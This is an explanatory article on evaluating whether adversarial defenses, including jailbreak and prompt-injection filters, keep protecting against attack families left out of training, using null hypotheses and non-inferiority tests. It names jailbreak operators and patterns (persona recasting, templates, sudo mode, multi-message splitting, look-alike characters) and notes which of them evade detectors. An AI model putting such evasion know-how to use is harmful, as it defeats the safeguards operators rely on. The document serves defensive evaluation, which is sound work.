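# Testing whether an adversarial defense covers attack families it was not trained on

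## What it means for a defense to cover an unseen attack

In an adversarial attack on a machine-learning model, someone alters an input so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. A defense is any training method, filter or detector meant to stop such attacks. Developers usually build a defense from attacks they know and then credit it with stopping attacks in general. However, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defenses that researchers evaluated against fairly weak attackers and that more powerful attacks later broke.

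To check whether a defense covers an unseen attack, the tester leaves one kind of attack out of the defense's training, attacks the finished defense with it, and measures how much protection remains. This requires a clear definition of "one kind of attack" and of how the omitted attack differs from those used in training.

### Basic terms

An attacker might add faint noise to a photograph so that an image classifier misclassifies it, though a person still recognizes the object. A common defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such images during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. An attacker might also reword a harmful request until a chatbot answers it. The developer might respond with a filter that checks every request and blocks those it scores as harmful.

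An operator is a rule that turns an input into an attack input. "Add noise that changes no pixel by more than a set amount" is an operator for images, and "paraphrase the request" is one for text. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Its automated pipeline attacks language models with five operators, which restate a prompt, add a misleading constraint, recast the task under a persona, append conflicting requirements, or wrap the prompt in a jailbreak template (a jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse).

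An attack family is a group of operators or attacks that work by the same means. For images, noise operators could form one family, and operators that rotate or crop the picture could form another. For text, an evaluator might put all spelling changes in one family and all wording changes in another. These boundaries are conventions, and another evaluator could reasonably treat spelling and wording changes as a single family of surface edits. A claim about "unseen families" therefore means little until the evaluator states where the boundaries lie.

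The usual score is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful. If a classifier mislabels 30 of 100 noisy photographs, the rate is 30%. For a chatbot, a person, another language model or a crude search for certain phrases must judge whether each answer really complied with the harmful request, and errors in that judgment become errors in the score. For a detector, the matching figure is the share of attacks it misses.

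A filter that blocks every input has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so testers also report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. An image detector that flags 5 of 100 untouched photographs has a false-positive rate of 5%, as does a text filter that blocks 5 of 100 innocent questions about household chemicals. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats the scoring of red-team exercises (deliberate attacks by testers) as a two-class classification problem, benign versus jailbreak. Its measures include specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

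Attacks also differ in whether the attacker takes the defense into account. A static attack set is a fixed list prepared without reference to the defense under test, such as a folder of noisy photographs made to fool some other classifier, or a published collection of jailbreak prompts. An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), define it as an attack that the adversary constructs after the defense is completely specified, with knowledge of that defense, and limited only by the threat model (the stated limits on what the attacker may know and do). For images, this can mean optimizing the noise against the classifier and its defense together. For text, it can mean rewording a request until the filter being tested lets it pass. A test that uses adaptive attacks can still miss weaknesses.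 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks.

### The parts of an attack

Two attacks can differ in one respect and agree in all others, so it helps to split an attack into parts.

| Part | Image attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | An answer the chatbot should refuse to give |
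| Starting input | A photograph of a stop sign | A harmful request in plain words |
| Operator | Adding noise | Misspelling words |
| Operator strength | Largest change to any pixel | Share of letters changed |
| Search procedure | Many small steps along the model's gradient | Trying variants until one passes |

The gradient in the last row is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Chouldechova and colleagues divide text attacks in a similar way, into a base prompt, a transformation of that prompt, a method for constructing transformations, and a judge that decides whether the attack met its goal.

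*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) carried the idea furthest for attacks that add small perturbations. It split well-known attacks into a "surface", which encodes the directions that look promising, and a "traveler", which moves the input along them. A surface combines one of four loss functions (the quantity the attack pushes up or down), one of three saliency maps (rules for ranking which features to change) and one of three norms (ways to measure the size of a change). A traveler combines one of four optimizers with the choice of whether to start from a random nearby point and the choice of whether to rewrite the variables so that pixel values stay in their legal range. Together, these options give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which eight were already known and 568 were unexplored.

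None of the 576 attacks was best in every case. On images of handwritten digits, Sheatsley and colleagues compared how much distortion each attack needed to push accuracy below 1%. When they measured distortion by the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between the original and altered images, the best recombination needed half as much as the Carlini-Wagner attack. When they measured it by the largest change to any pixel, the best recombination needed 8% less than the best familiar attack. A defense that holds against the eight familiar attacks may therefore face a stronger one built entirely from their components.

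All 576 attacks perturb the features of an input. The three norms determine how the size of a perturbation is measured, and the other components give 192 ways to search for an effective one under each norm. An evaluator could therefore test a defense on hundreds of attacks that are new to it and still cover only the family of small perturbations.

### Five grades of novelty

Take a text filter that stands in front of a chatbot. Its developer trained it on harmful requests under two operators, paraphrase and misspelling, with one letter in twenty wrong in the misspelled examples. No training example combined the two. A later attack can be new to this filter in five ways, in rough order of distance from the training data:

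1. A new input under a known operator: a paraphrase of a harmful request that was absent from the training data.
2. A known operator at an untrained strength: misspelling that alters one letter in five.
3. A new combination of known operators: a paraphrase that also contains misspellings.
4. A new operator in a known family: look-alike symbols in place of letters, which change the spelling by a rule other than ordinary typing errors.
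5. A new family: a request that the attacker spreads over several messages, each harmless on its own.

Ordinary machine-learning tests measure success on new inputs, and a defense should achieve at least that. Even for this kind of test, the choice of inputs matters. Khandelwal's operator that adds a misleading constraint earned the attacker an average reward of 1.00 on reasoning and tool-use prompts but only 0.33 on prompts that tested instruction-following. The study was small, with 45 starting prompts and a deliberately weak target model, but it gives a reason not to assume that an operator behaves the same way on every type of request.

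Making an attack stronger can defeat a defense even when the operator stays the same. If one letter in twenty is wrong at random, about 23% of five-letter words contain an error; if one in five is wrong, about 67% do. A filter that recognizes whole words keeps most of its evidence in the first case and loses most of it in the second. Combining operators can also defeat a defense. A paraphrase leaves the spelling intact and a misspelling leaves the choice of words intact, so a filter can learn to rely on whichever clue remains, but an attack that uses both operators removes both clues.

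*Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) tests recognition of untrained transformations, with no attacker involved. Networks were trained on handwritten digits at five of ten rotations, from −72° to 72°, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply outside that range. In another experiment, the training digits were shifted horizontally or vertically but never both, and accuracy dropped quickly on digits shifted in both directions. Networks of a different design, which represent the transformation internally and can apply it repeatedly, stayed accurate across most of the untrained range, so the failure isn't inevitable. However, accuracy inside the trained range would not have distinguished the two designs, and the experiments used simple digits rather than adversarial attacks.

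An attack operator left out of training may exploit a gap that no amount of training on the old one would reveal. For example, a filter might run a spelling corrector before it scores a request. The corrector could handle typing errors at any plausible strength but do nothing about look-alike characters. Splitting a request across several messages poses a more basic problem, because a filter that scores one message at a time never receives the whole request at once, and training it on more single messages cannot supply the missing information.

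Strengthening a defense against one attack can reduce its protection against another. Researchers at OpenAI hardened image models against noise that was limited in how much it could change any one pixel. At first this also helped against noise that was limited in its total change across all pixels, but further hardening reduced robustness to this second kind while robustness to the first stayed about the same. Attackers in the field may also use methods other than noise. Vassilev and colleagues describe an examination of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The examiners found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimized noise.

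The grades order attacks by their distance from training, not by difficulty, so each grade needs its own test. For example, our filter might fail on heavy misspelling but catch some requests from an entirely new family because the attacker left a telltale word in place.

The search procedure has no grade of its own, since a tester can search weakly or hard at any of the five grades, but it can still decide the result. *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that a classifier with standard adversarial training on the fast gradient sign method, which computes its noise in one step, fails against projected gradient descent, which refines the noise over many steps. Both attacks can add noise under the same limit. The paper's own network, trained only on the one-step attack, did become more robust to the many-step one, so changing the search procedure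 does not always defeat a defense.

Authors often use "unseen" or "unknown" without saying which grade they mean. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) tested an image defense on seven attacks and called one of them, DeepFool, unknown because it was absent from the training set. But DeepFool is one of the eight familiar attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues rebuilt from interchangeable components, and like the fast gradient sign method, it uses the model's gradients to find a small perturbation. If the evaluator counts all such perturbations as one family, the result supports a claim about a new attack within a known family, but not about new families.

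### The null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is a claim that a tester provisionally assumes and looks for evidence against. In a drug trial, it is usually that the drug makes no difference. If the results would be very improbable under that assumption, the tester rejects it. For defenses, the extrapolation null is the hypothesis that protection does not carry over, to a stated degree, to held-out operators or families (the next section gives its formal versions). This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the defense is general. The phrase "operator-extrapolation null hypothesis" describes this starting assumption and is not an established term in the research literature. "Operator extrapolation" also has an unrelated meaning in research on neural networks that learn mathematical operators. *Graph In-Context Operator Networks for Generalizable Spatiotemporal Prediction* (Wu, Yu and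 colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model trained on air-quality forecasts 1 to 24 hours ahead and then tested on forecasts 48 hours ahead.

Suppose a tester draws attacks from one held-out family, and 60 of 100 succeed without the filter and 40 of 100 with it. The simplest null hypothesis is that the filter makes no difference to this family. If that were true and every attempt had an even chance of success, a drop of 20 or more would occur about three times in a thousand, so the tester has good grounds to reject the null. With only ten attempts on each side and a drop from six successes to four, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in four. The tester could not reject the null, but would not have shown that the filter fails to protect, because so small a test could easily miss a real effect.

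Rejection in the larger test shows only that the filter reduces success on this family by some amount, and 40 attacks in 100 still get through. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement about the attacks that were run from an inferential claim about the wider population they are meant to represent. The 100 attempts can represent other attacks that the tester might have drawn from the same source in the same way, but not attacks by an adaptive attacker who studies the filter first or attacks from a family the tester did not sample.

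## How to write the null hypothesis

### The burden of proof

Critics of a defense have usually had to produce inputs that defeat it, because finding a mistake in its evaluation did not count as a break. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, mainly wanted to know whether the original evaluations of the thirteen defenses they studied were adequate, yet they also built a stronger attack on each one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) argued that this custom puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They liken a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof that P ≠ NP (a famous unproved conjecture in computer science) by finding a flaw in it, without having to show that P = NP. Zimmermann and colleagues want the same rule for defenses, since "the null hypothesis for a defense should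 be that it is not robust."

Calling a defense robust means that no attacker within the stated limits can beat it, so the evaluation has to show that a successful attack is impossible. Failed attacks are weak evidence for this, because the model may be robust or the attack may be too weak to find an adversarial input that exists. Evaluation errors therefore tend to make a defense look more robust than it is. The history of broken defenses is consistent with this, and Zimmermann and colleagues add that the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen defenses failed a test they devised for detecting weak attacks.

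If attacks from a held-out family rarely get past a filter, the filter may cover that family, or the tester may have run the attacks badly. We can't tell which from the success rate alone.

The comparison with theorems is a little loose, because mathematicians treat an unproved statement as open rather than false. Zimmermann and colleagues allow for this by saying that a defense may still work when its evaluation fails their test, but that the evaluation gives no reason to believe it does. The presumption is best understood as a rule about who has to supply the evidence, not as an estimate of how likely a defense is to work.

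A developer could object that nobody can satisfy such a presumption. Herley (2016) gives the grounds for this objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, though he writes about computer security in general. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it, because the claim sets no date.

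Even a formally verified system can be vulnerable to attacks its proof doesn't cover. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines whose developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to verify, among other things, that it kept secrets confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack violated that guarantee by inferring secrets from small differences in execution time, which the proof had not covered. Böhme concludes that we have to assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system. No experiment could reject the null hypothesis "some attack, somewhere, will beat this defense", so the developer would be right to complain about being tested against it.

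The reply is to write a narrower null. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) agree that robustness is a "negative goal", which requires showing that no attack works, but they tie it to a threat model. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If a developer promises robustness to noise with an ℓ2 size of at most 1.5, a critic who succeeds with noise limited instead by its largest change to any pixel has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defense. Herley similarly concedes that an observer can check that a system meets a stated set of goals, even though nobody can observe that it is secure. Whether those goals are enough remains open, and an attacker who succeeds outside them can show that they are not.

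A defense that stops only some attacks is still useful. Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets, which catch fish even though some slip through. The presumption that a defense is weak also need not be permanent. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that adversarial training and its variants had held up so far.

The extrapolation null is even narrower than the null Zimmermann and colleagues propose. Theirs concerns whether any adversarial input exists within the attacker's limits, while the extrapolation null concerns the success rates of attacks of a stated strength from families the tester names. Data can reject the extrapolation null, and a developer whose defense passes earns credit for its performance against those families at that strength.

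### Three success rates for each family

For each attack family f, the tester measures three attack success rates:

- U, the rate against the model with no defense;
- S, the rate against the defense when its training included f, so that f was "seen";
- H, the rate against the defense when its training left f out, so that f was "held out".

With six families, the developer trains the defense seven times, once on all six and six times with a different family left out. For each family, the tester measures S on the version trained on all six and H on the version trained without that family. U − S is the protection gain when the family is seen in training, and U − H is the gain when it is held out.

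The figures below are invented. They describe a text filter and six attack families, in percent, with gains in percentage points.

| Family | U | S | H | Gain when seen (U − S) | Gain when held out (U − H) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 50 | 0.91 |
| B | 50 | 4 | 42 | 46 | 8 | 0.17 |
| C | 70 | 8 | 25 | 62 | 45 | 0.73 |
| D | 40 | 3 | 36 | 37 | 4 | 0.11 |
| E | 55 | 6 | 50 | 49 | 5 | 0.10 |
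| F | 65 | 4 | 20 | 61 | 45 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 56.7 | 5.0 | 30.5 | 51.7 | 26.2 | 0.51 |

A developer who reported only S could say that the filter cuts attack success from 57% to 5%, but against families it was not trained on, the filter cuts success only to about 30%. The retention of 0.51 in the bottom row is the ratio of the two mean gains, 26.2 divided by 51.7. Averaging the six separate ratios would give 0.46, because that method gives family D, where the filter had the least room to reduce attack success, as much weight as family C. Either method is defensible, but the tester has to choose one beforehand, because the filter would meet a required retention of 0.5 under the first and miss it under the second.

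### Three nulls and what their rejection supports

The weakest useful null is that the defense provides no gain on held-out families:

mean(U − H) ≤ 0

The inequality in the null hypothesis also covers a defense that makes attacks more successful. Rejecting this null supports only the claim that the defense lowers attack success on average across the families it was not trained on. In the invented table, the mean gain is 26.2 points, but families A, C and F account for 140 of the 157 points gained across the six families, and the filter barely affects B, D and E.

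A developer who says that a defense "generalizes" usually means more than a gain above zero. The null of insufficient retention sets a higher bar:

mean[(U − H) − ρ(U − S)] ≤ 0

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the seen gain, between 0 and 1, that the tester requires the defense to keep. Rejecting this null supports the claim that the defense keeps more than that share of its average protection when the family is new. With ρ at 0.5, the table gives an average of 26.2 − 25.8, or about 0.3 points. The six values behind that average range from −19.5 for family E to 22.5 for family A, so 0.3 is much too close to zero to reject the null. With ρ at 0.6, the average falls to −4.8.

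A developer can raise retention by making the defense worse on the families it was trained on. If S in the table averaged 30% and H stayed the same, the mean gain on seen families would drop to 26.7 points and retention would rise to 0.98, although the filter would block no more attacks from held-out families. Even a defense that raises attack success by 10 points on seen families and by 2 on held-out ones would pass, because the formula with ρ = 0.5 gives −2 + 5 = 3. A tester should therefore confirm that U − S is clearly positive and reject the no-gain null as well before relying on retention.

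Averages also hide the family an attacker would pick. An attacker who knows the filter in the table has no reason to spread attempts evenly over six families, and will use E, which still succeeds half the time. The null of a weak worst case deals with this:

max H ≥ τ

The threshold τ (tau) is a success rate that the tester considers too high to accept. Rejecting this null supports the claim that attacks from every held-out family tested succeed less often than τ. The tester needs good evidence for each family separately, since a single exception prevents rejection. In the example, family E prevents rejection at any τ of 50% or lower, even though attacks from family A succeed only one time in ten.

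The worst-case claim covers the family with the largest H, but H is an average over attempts, so individual attacks in that family may still succeed every time. Random attempts are also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. The largest H among six families also doesn't limit H for a seventh. The mean H of the six can at least estimate the mean for a wider population of families, if the six are a fair sample of it.

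Each of the three nulls also needs a condition, such as "at a false-positive rate of no more than 1%", which the tester applies to every trained version of the defense. Without this condition, a filter that blocks everything would pass the no-gain and worst-case tests.

### Why "no difference" is the wrong null

A developer who wants to show that a defense covers new families might instead choose the null hypothesis that average attack success is the same for seen and held-out families, or mean(H − S) = 0. If the test doesn't reject it, the developer can report "no significant difference" between the two, which readers could mistake for evidence of coverage.

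However, this puts the burden back on the critic and rewards poor experiments. In the table, attacks from family B succeed 4% of the time when the family is seen and 42% when it is held out. Suppose these are the true rates and the tester runs only ten attacks against each version of the filter. One gets through when B was seen and four when it was held out. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about three times in ten, so the tester can't reject "no difference". With ten attacks on each side, a standard exact test at the 5% level would fail to reject it in about 70% of such studies, even though the true success rate is ten times as high for the held-out version. Smaller and noisier studies fail to reject even more often, which gives a developer who wants a favorable result a reason to run one.

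The same null causes the opposite problem in a very large study. If the true rates were 4% and 5%, enough attempts would make the difference statistically significant, and the developer would have to report a failure to generalize over a loss of one percentage point. Hardly anyone believes that a defense performs exactly as well on attacks it wasn't trained on, so rejecting exact equality is uninformative, and the test should address how large the loss could be instead.

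### Non-inferiority testing

Drug regulators have long faced a version of this problem. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, giving some patients a placebo can be unethical, so investigators compare a new drug with the established one, usually to show that the new drug is not much worse. A non-inferiority test does this by making "too much worse" the null hypothesis. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) writes that null as C − T ≥ M, where C is the effect of the established drug (the control), T is the effect of the new drug, and M is a margin that the investigators fix in advance. Investigators reject the null only if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for C − T, roughly the range of losses compatible with the data, lies below M.

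The null of insufficient retention has the same form. The defense trained on the family takes the place of the established drug, the defense trained without it takes the place of the new drug, and the undefended model takes the place of the placebo. The protection lost by holding a family out is (U − S) − (U − H), which simplifies to H − S. The null then reads:

mean(H − S) ≥ (1 − ρ) × mean(U − S)

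The right-hand side is the margin. In the invented example, the mean loss is 25.5 points, and the margin is 25.8 points when ρ is 0.5.

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the established drug, so ruling out a loss of M1 shows that the new drug has some effect. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss, and it can never exceed M1. Setting ρ to zero makes the margin for a defense equal to its whole seen gain, which turns the retention null into the no-gain null. The FDA insists on strict statistical assurance for M1 but allows some judgment if the interval runs slightly past M2. The same priority seems reasonable for defenses, because whether retention is 0.5 or 0.6 doesn't matter if the developer can't show any gain on new families.

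Non-inferiority testing handles both cases in which a null hypothesis of "no difference" misleads. In one of the FDA's examples, two drugs perform identically on average, but the interval extends beyond M1. The trial has not shown non-inferiority because the data are too imprecise to exclude a large loss. In another, the whole interval lies between zero and M1, which shows that the new drug is somewhat worse but still meets the standard. In the small study of family B, one attack in ten succeeded on one side and four in ten on the other, giving a standard 95% interval for the loss of about −8 to 60 points. That interval includes the margin for B at ρ = 0.5, which is 23 points, so the study is inconclusive and the tester has to run more attacks before claiming coverage.

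When two drugs perform alike in a trial, both may have worked or neither may have. Regulators call a trial's ability to reveal a real difference its assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that the best way, scientifically, to compare two drugs is a trial in which one group gets the new drug, one the established drug and one a placebo. The usual obstacle is that giving patients a placebo can be unethical. Someone testing a defense has no patients to protect and can measure U by running the attacks on an undefended model, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. If U for some family is only 5%, a low H gives almost no information about the defense.

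Measuring U is not enough, because an attack that works on an undefended model may still be too weak for a defended one. Some defenses disturb the gradients that an attack follows, as Carlini and colleagues describe, and the attack then fails even though adversarial inputs remain. Careless work tends to hide a real benefit in an ordinary placebo-controlled drug trial, but the FDA warns that it can create a false success in a non-inferiority trial. A poorly run attack on a defended model helps the developer under all three nulls, including the one about simple gain, because it lowers H.

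### Choosing ρ and τ before seeing the data

The invented filter's retention was 0.51. After seeing these results, a developer could easily justify requiring a retention of one half, and might set τ at 55%, just above the 50% for family E. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing margins after the fact, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data did not influence the choice. For a defense, the equivalent is to write down ρ, τ, the list of families and the false-positive limit before anyone runs a held-out attack.

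The tester can choose ρ by working backwards from the attack success rate that would be tolerable on new families. Suppose earlier tests on other families put the undefended success rate near 57% and the seen rate near 5%, and the company running the chatbot can tolerate an average of 15% on new families, perhaps because human reviewers catch most of the attacks that get through. The required retention is then (57 − 15) / (57 − 5), or about 0.81. The filter in the table, with 0.51, falls well short. Another company that used the filter only to reduce its reviewers' workload might tolerate 35%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.42. The table's filter is above that, although six families with such uneven results would be weak evidence that it meets the requirement.

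Copying a fraction from medicine to set the margin would be a mistake. The FDA describes a trial that compared reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, with the older drug streptokinase. Placebo-controlled trials had shown that streptokinase reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. Clinicians decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that lower limit, so the trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points. They chose one half for a particular disease. For a chatbot filter, a margin of 1.05 points would be very demanding, but allowing the loss of half of a large effect could be disastrous.

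The European draft makes this last point in general terms. A drug's large benefit does not by itself justify letting its successor lose a large part of that benefit, so a fraction needs a separate argument about what the loss would mean for patients. In the invented table, ρ = 0.5 would permit a held-out success rate of 39% for family C but only 21.5% for family D, because C is the more effective attack to begin with. That difference makes little sense if attacks from both families produce equally harmful answers, which is a good reason to state an absolute ceiling τ alongside ρ.

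Some statisticians would drop the required fraction. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European pharmaceutical industry, commented on an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance that ruling out M1 should be enough to show that a drug works, since the choice of a fraction to preserve is subjective and often poorly understood. The equivalent for defenses would be to test only the no-gain null and report retention as an estimate with its uncertainty. This is sensible when the developer claims only that the defense helps against new families. It isn't enough when the claim is that protection carries over largely intact, because a gain of two points could be enough to reject the no-gain null. The FDA's reason for M2 is similar. If an effective drug prevents deaths, a replacement isn't acceptable if it keeps only a small part of that effect.

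The choice of τ should depend more on how many attempts an attacker can make than on any convention. If each attempt succeeds with probability τ, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − τ)ⁿ. At a τ of 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a τ of about 0.5%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a service that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests can tolerate a higher τ than one that allows unlimited retries. Even so, choosing τ this way requires the tester to state how many attempts an attacker gets and how much harm a single success would do.

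A threshold also has to be low enough that a defense with no effect would fail the test. In the table, attacks from family D succeed 40% of the time with no filter. With τ at 45%, D would stay below the ceiling even if the filter did nothing, so the worst-case null cannot replace the test of gain.

Developers sometimes want a looser margin because their defense has another advantage, such as fewer false positives or lower cost. The FDA accepts that a larger M2 may be justified if a drug has been shown to have an important advantage, while the European draft does not allow investigators to justify a wider margin at the planning stage with an advantage they only assume. The European position is safer for a defense. A developer can measure the false-positive rate and report it beside the retention, and the people who deploy the filter can decide how much retention they would give up for fewer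 false positives.

A justified margin sometimes requires more evidence than a tester can collect. With only six attack families, for example, a tester may have no realistic chance of rejecting the null at ρ = 0.8 and may be tempted to lower ρ until the study can succeed. Under the European draft, investigators in that position should acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate efficacy at the expected standard. The tester of a defense can likewise keep ρ at 0.8, report the estimated retention with its interval, and leave the null unrejected.

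## How to choose and separate the held-out families

To measure H, the success rate on a held-out family f, the tester needs a version of the defense that f has not influenced. Removing f from the training data isn't always enough. The developer may have used f to set the threshold or choose the model, and the filter may have been exposed to the same harmful requests under another operator. Any of these can make H lower than it would be for a new family.

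### The leave-one-family-out procedure

The steps below are for a text filter, but they work the same way for an image or malware detector.

1. Write down the families and the rule that assigns an attack to one of them, along with ρ, τ and the false-positive limit.
2. Give every underlying harmful request an identifier and divide the requests into training, validation and test groups. Do this before applying any operator, and keep every variant of a request in the same group as the original.
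3. Divide the harmless inputs in the same way. Reserve at least one source of harmless text for the final test and use it nowhere else.
4. Train the defense on all families. Set its threshold on the validation group so that it meets the false-positive limit, then freeze it.
5. Remove family f from the training and validation groups and retrain from the original starting point. Continuing from the version in step 4 would not work, because that version has already learned from f.
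6. Set a new threshold for the retrained version, using only harmless validation inputs and attacks from the remaining families. Then freeze this version too.
7. Attack the retrained version with test-group requests under f and record H. Do the same to the version from step 4 to get S, and to the undefended model to get U.
8. Run both versions on the harmless test data and record their false-positive rates.
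9. Put f back and repeat steps 5 to 8 for the next family.

The retrained version needs its own threshold because two versions of a filter rarely score inputs on the same scale. Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text a model will process) in the benchmark *PIDS-Bench*. They trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. This variation is also a reason to train each version several times and average the results.

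The same detector shows why the harmless test data should include a new source. It flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in ordinary test data, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that touched on subjects such as security or system instructions.

A filter may also catch a new family only because it flags anything in an unfamiliar format. Shire and Kim put harmless prompts into new formats, for example by surrounding them with other text, and their three detectors flagged 78% to 81% of the reformatted prompts. The prompts were already difficult, since the detectors had flagged 38% to 47% of the set they came from, but the new formats made false positives much more common. If an operator can be applied to harmless text, the tester should do so and count the false positives, for example by testing the filter on misspelled innocent questions.

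Removing a large family also shrinks the training set, so a drop in detection may partly reflect having less data. To check, the tester can delete the same number of attacks at random from across all the families and train a control version on the rest. If the control detects the held-out family about as well as the full version, the loss of data doesn't explain the drop.

Retraining takes the most compute. Six families require seven versions, or 35 training runs with five random seeds per version. That is easy for a small classifier but may be impractical for a large language model. A tester who can hold out only two or three families should choose them before seeing any results.

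### How the boundary changes the answer

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. They sorted the jailbreaks by strategy into 15 patterns, grouped under four broader types. For each of the five patterns with enough examples, they trained the classifier without that pattern and then tested it on that pattern.

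| Pattern removed | Broader type | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 4% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 8% |

When the classifier had trained on every pattern, it missed 1.7% on average. The three privilege-escalation patterns all tell the model that it has special powers or permissions, so removing one left two similar patterns in training. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the nearly perfect results to this. Ethical appeal, which offers the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, was the only pattern of its type and had the highest miss rate.

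An evaluator who treats each pattern as a family could report that the classifier caught every jailbreak from two unseen families. But if each broader type is a family, the evaluator would have to hold out all three privilege-escalation patterns together, and these experiments don't show how well the classifier would do then. Only the ethical-appeal result comes from a held-out family under both definitions.

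The results are weak evidence that unusual strategies are harder to detect, because they include only one strategy without close relatives. The patterns were also not cleanly separated. Hawkins and colleagues had category labels for only some of their jailbreaks, so they trained further classifiers to label the rest. They report an accuracy above 80% for every label, but that figure is uninformative for rare labels. Only 10 of the 272 jailbreaks in their table of patterns are ethical appeals, so a classifier that never used that label would be right about 96% of the time. Any ethical appeal that the classifiers mislabeled would have stayed in the training data.

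A tester can avoid relying on a single boundary between families by running the test twice, first removing one attack pattern from the training data and then removing its whole type. If detection stays high both times, the defense didn't need the other patterns of that type. If detection falls only the second time, the good first result depended on those patterns, and the developer can claim coverage only of new variants within a known type.

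### Leaving out operators, combinations or later attacks

A family is not the only thing a tester can leave out, and each choice answers a different question.

| Left out | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | Coverage of a new operator whose relatives are known | Coverage of new families |
| A combination of operators | Coverage of known operators used together | Coverage of any new operator |
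| One family | Coverage of a family with no relatives in training | Coverage of families not on the list |
| One dataset | Coverage of text from a new source | Whether the attacks were new in kind |
| Attacks published after the freeze | Coverage of attacks from that period | Which of those attacks were new in kind |

To leave out an operator, the tester follows the same steps but removes one kind of spelling change, such as look-alike characters, and keeps the others. To leave out a combination, the tester keeps both operators in training but removes every example that uses them together. Six operators form 15 pairs, so the tester can remove several pairs and still train on each operator in other pairs.

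Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, went further and separated the components of the attacks. Their detector, DeFuse, looks for planted instructions that lie dormant until a later condition is met. They generated training attacks from five pools of components: sentence patterns, opening phrases, condition words, triggers and malicious instructions. To test DeFuse on unseen attacks, they split every pool 70/30, trained on attacks from the larger parts, tested on attacks from the smaller parts, and checked that no text overlapped. Over ten such splits, DeFuse caught 88.0% of the unseen attacks and flagged 4.7% of harmless documents.

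This is harder than recombining familiar parts, because all five parts are new at once. However, Szczepaniak and colleagues point out that they split the attacks by wording, not by the attacker's goal. Training might include an instruction to steal a password while the test includes the same instruction in different words. The test attacks also kept the conditional structure that defines the family, so the result supports a claim about new wordings within a known family. To test new goals, the tester would have to put all instructions with the same goal on the same side of the split.

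In a time-based holdout, the developer freezes the defense on a set date and the tester collects attacks published afterwards. The developer can't have trained on these attacks or drawn the boundaries between families to suit the defense. But a later date doesn't guarantee a new method, because people keep publishing variants of old attacks. The tester should sort the later attacks into the existing families and report separately on those that fit none of them. Published attacks are also a selected sample, since researchers are more likely to publish an attack that beats current defenses.

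The DeFuse experiments include something close to a time-based holdout. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three detectors that other teams had already released, without training them on conditional attacks, and then retrained all three on such attacks. The catch rates below use thresholds that allow 1% false positives. Without a detector, all attacks pass, so U is 100% and the protection gain equals the catch rate.

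| Detector | Caught as released | Caught after retraining | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 0.60 |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 0.45 |
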